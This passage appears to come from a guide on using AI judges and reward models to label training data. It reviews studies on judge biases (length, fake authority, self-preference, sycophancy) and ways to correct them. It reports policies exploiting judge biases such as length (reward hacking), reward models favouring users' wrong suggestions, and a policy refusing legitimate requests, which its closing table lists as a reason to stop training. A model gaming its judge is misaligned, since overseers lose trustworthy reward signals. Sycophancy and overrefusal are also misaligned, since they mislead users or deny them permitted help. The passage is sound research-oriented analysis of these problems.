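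An ensemble reduces the effect of each judge's quirks but not of the biases the judges share. In the same experiments, training under four different judges raised the share of answers that reached a 4,000-character limit from 4 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent, so an average of those judges would still reward length. A shared bias is also why the five-judge jury still taught students to stop naming former capitals. An explicit length penalty worked better against length bias, cutting the share of answers at the limit from 43 to 0.2 per cent with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with no loss of score.

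The disagreement filter has a more serious weakness, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If only one judge notices that an answer recommends a dangerous dose, the filter discards the warning. The developer should send such cases to people. Five per cent of 10,000 pairs is 500, which would cost about $2,500 at *PRIMEAPE*'s rate. People can start with the pairs in which a judge mentions serious harm.

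### Correcting a known bias

If the audit identifies a particular bias, the developer may be able to correct it without replacing the judge. If the reward is a weighted sum of named criteria, the easiest fix is to change a weight. Other fixes vary widely in how much sound judgment they remove along with the bias.

#### Asking the judge to check itself

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 500 pairs for each of seven biases. Each model then checked its verdict for that bias and decided again. This improved the results in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and bias. Gemma 4's accuracy on pairs that can bias a judge toward long answers rose from 76.4 to 91.6 per cent.

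Self-checking helped much less with fake authority. Claude Opus 4.6 got 106 pairs wrong when the incorrect answer cited invented experts, and self-checking fixed only 28 of them. The model often identified a citation as fabricated but still called its verdict unbiased. A warning in the original prompt fixed 62.

The developer also has to know which bias to ask about. With a prompt to look for "any systematic bias", Claude's accuracy on the length pairs rose by only 0.8 points, compared with 4.6 when the prompt named the bias. Yin and colleagues call the general prompt nearly as effective, which seems overstated for length bias.

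In their three new tests, including the one on authority, the tempting feature always appeared on the wrong answer, so a judge that simply marked down answers with citations would also do well. All the tests they built also have factual answers, so the method still needs checking on requests for advice or creative writing. If the critique and the second verdict each cost as much as the first verdict, the method triples the cost of labelling.

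#### Steering against self-preference

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to them to push the model towards some behaviour. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied steering to Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families supplied the reference verdicts.

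| Method | Biased self-votes reversed | Justified self-votes reversed | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by average difference, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering by optimisation, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on the reference verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The first method mostly taught the judge to vote against its own summary, whether or not that summary was better. Fine-tuning corrected fewer biased votes but did far less damage. The reference verdicts were also doubtful on the supposedly biased votes, where they mattered most. People agreed with the verdicts on only 43.8 per cent of those votes, compared with 80.2 per cent of all cases, so they mostly sided with the judge that the steering was meant to correct. Steering in this form isn't ready for use in a labelling pipeline.

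#### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct the preference model after training. For length, they collect the activations h for verbose and concise correct answers and take the difference between the two averages. Scaled to a length of 1, this gives a direction p. Before the model computes its reward, they remove the part of h that lies along it:

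corrected h = h − (p · h)p

Suppose the reward rises by 0.3 for each unit along p, and a verbose answer lies 2 units further along p than a concise one. The correction removes the resulting 0.6 difference between their rewards.

The method worked reasonably well for length, answer position and a dislike of expressions of doubt. On maths questions, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.076 to 0.007 across five reward models, and accuracy when picking the best of 64 answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Applying all the corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The correction requires no retraining, and finding one version of the length direction took only 293 prompts.

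The correction failed on sycophancy. The reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63 per cent of the time, even on questions they could answer correctly without it. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also found that all five models favoured or penalised the writing styles of particular language models, a bias they consider too entangled with content for a simple correction. This is a problem for self-labelling, where the main worry is a preference for the policy's own style. The researchers didn't train any policies on the corrected rewards, so the effect on a finished model is unknown.

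### Choosing a remedy and deciding when to stop

Before the first round, the developer should set the limits at which training will stop, because having an expensive run under way could bias that choice. After any remedy, the new labels must pass checks against the anchors and a fresh sample of human labels before training resumes.

| Finding | Likely cause | Next check | Remedy | Reason to stop training |
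|---|---|---|---|---|
| New judge does worse on old and new answers | The judge changed | Compare saved versions and prompts | Restore the old judge and relabel | Agreement stays below the limit |
| Both judges do worse on new answers | The answers changed | See whether people also disagree more | Retrain the judge on human-labelled new pairs | People prefer the previous policy's answers |
| Only the new judge fails, and only on new answers | Policy and judge moved together | Look for new habits in high-scoring answers | Tested outside judge, plus human labels | The judge's scores rise while human scores stay level or fall |
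| Agreement falls on one topic or principle | The judge reads a principle differently | Relabel that group with the old prompt | Clarify the principle and have people label the group | The policy refuses legitimate requests on that topic |
| Agreement is steady but a habit grows | A constant bias builds up over rounds | Test pairs that differ only in the habit | Correct the bias and keep the original reference model | The habit still grows after the correction |
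| Judges often disagree | Unclear criteria, or one judge has found a real fault | Have people read the disputed answers | Use human labels for those pairs | A minority warning of serious harm proves right |
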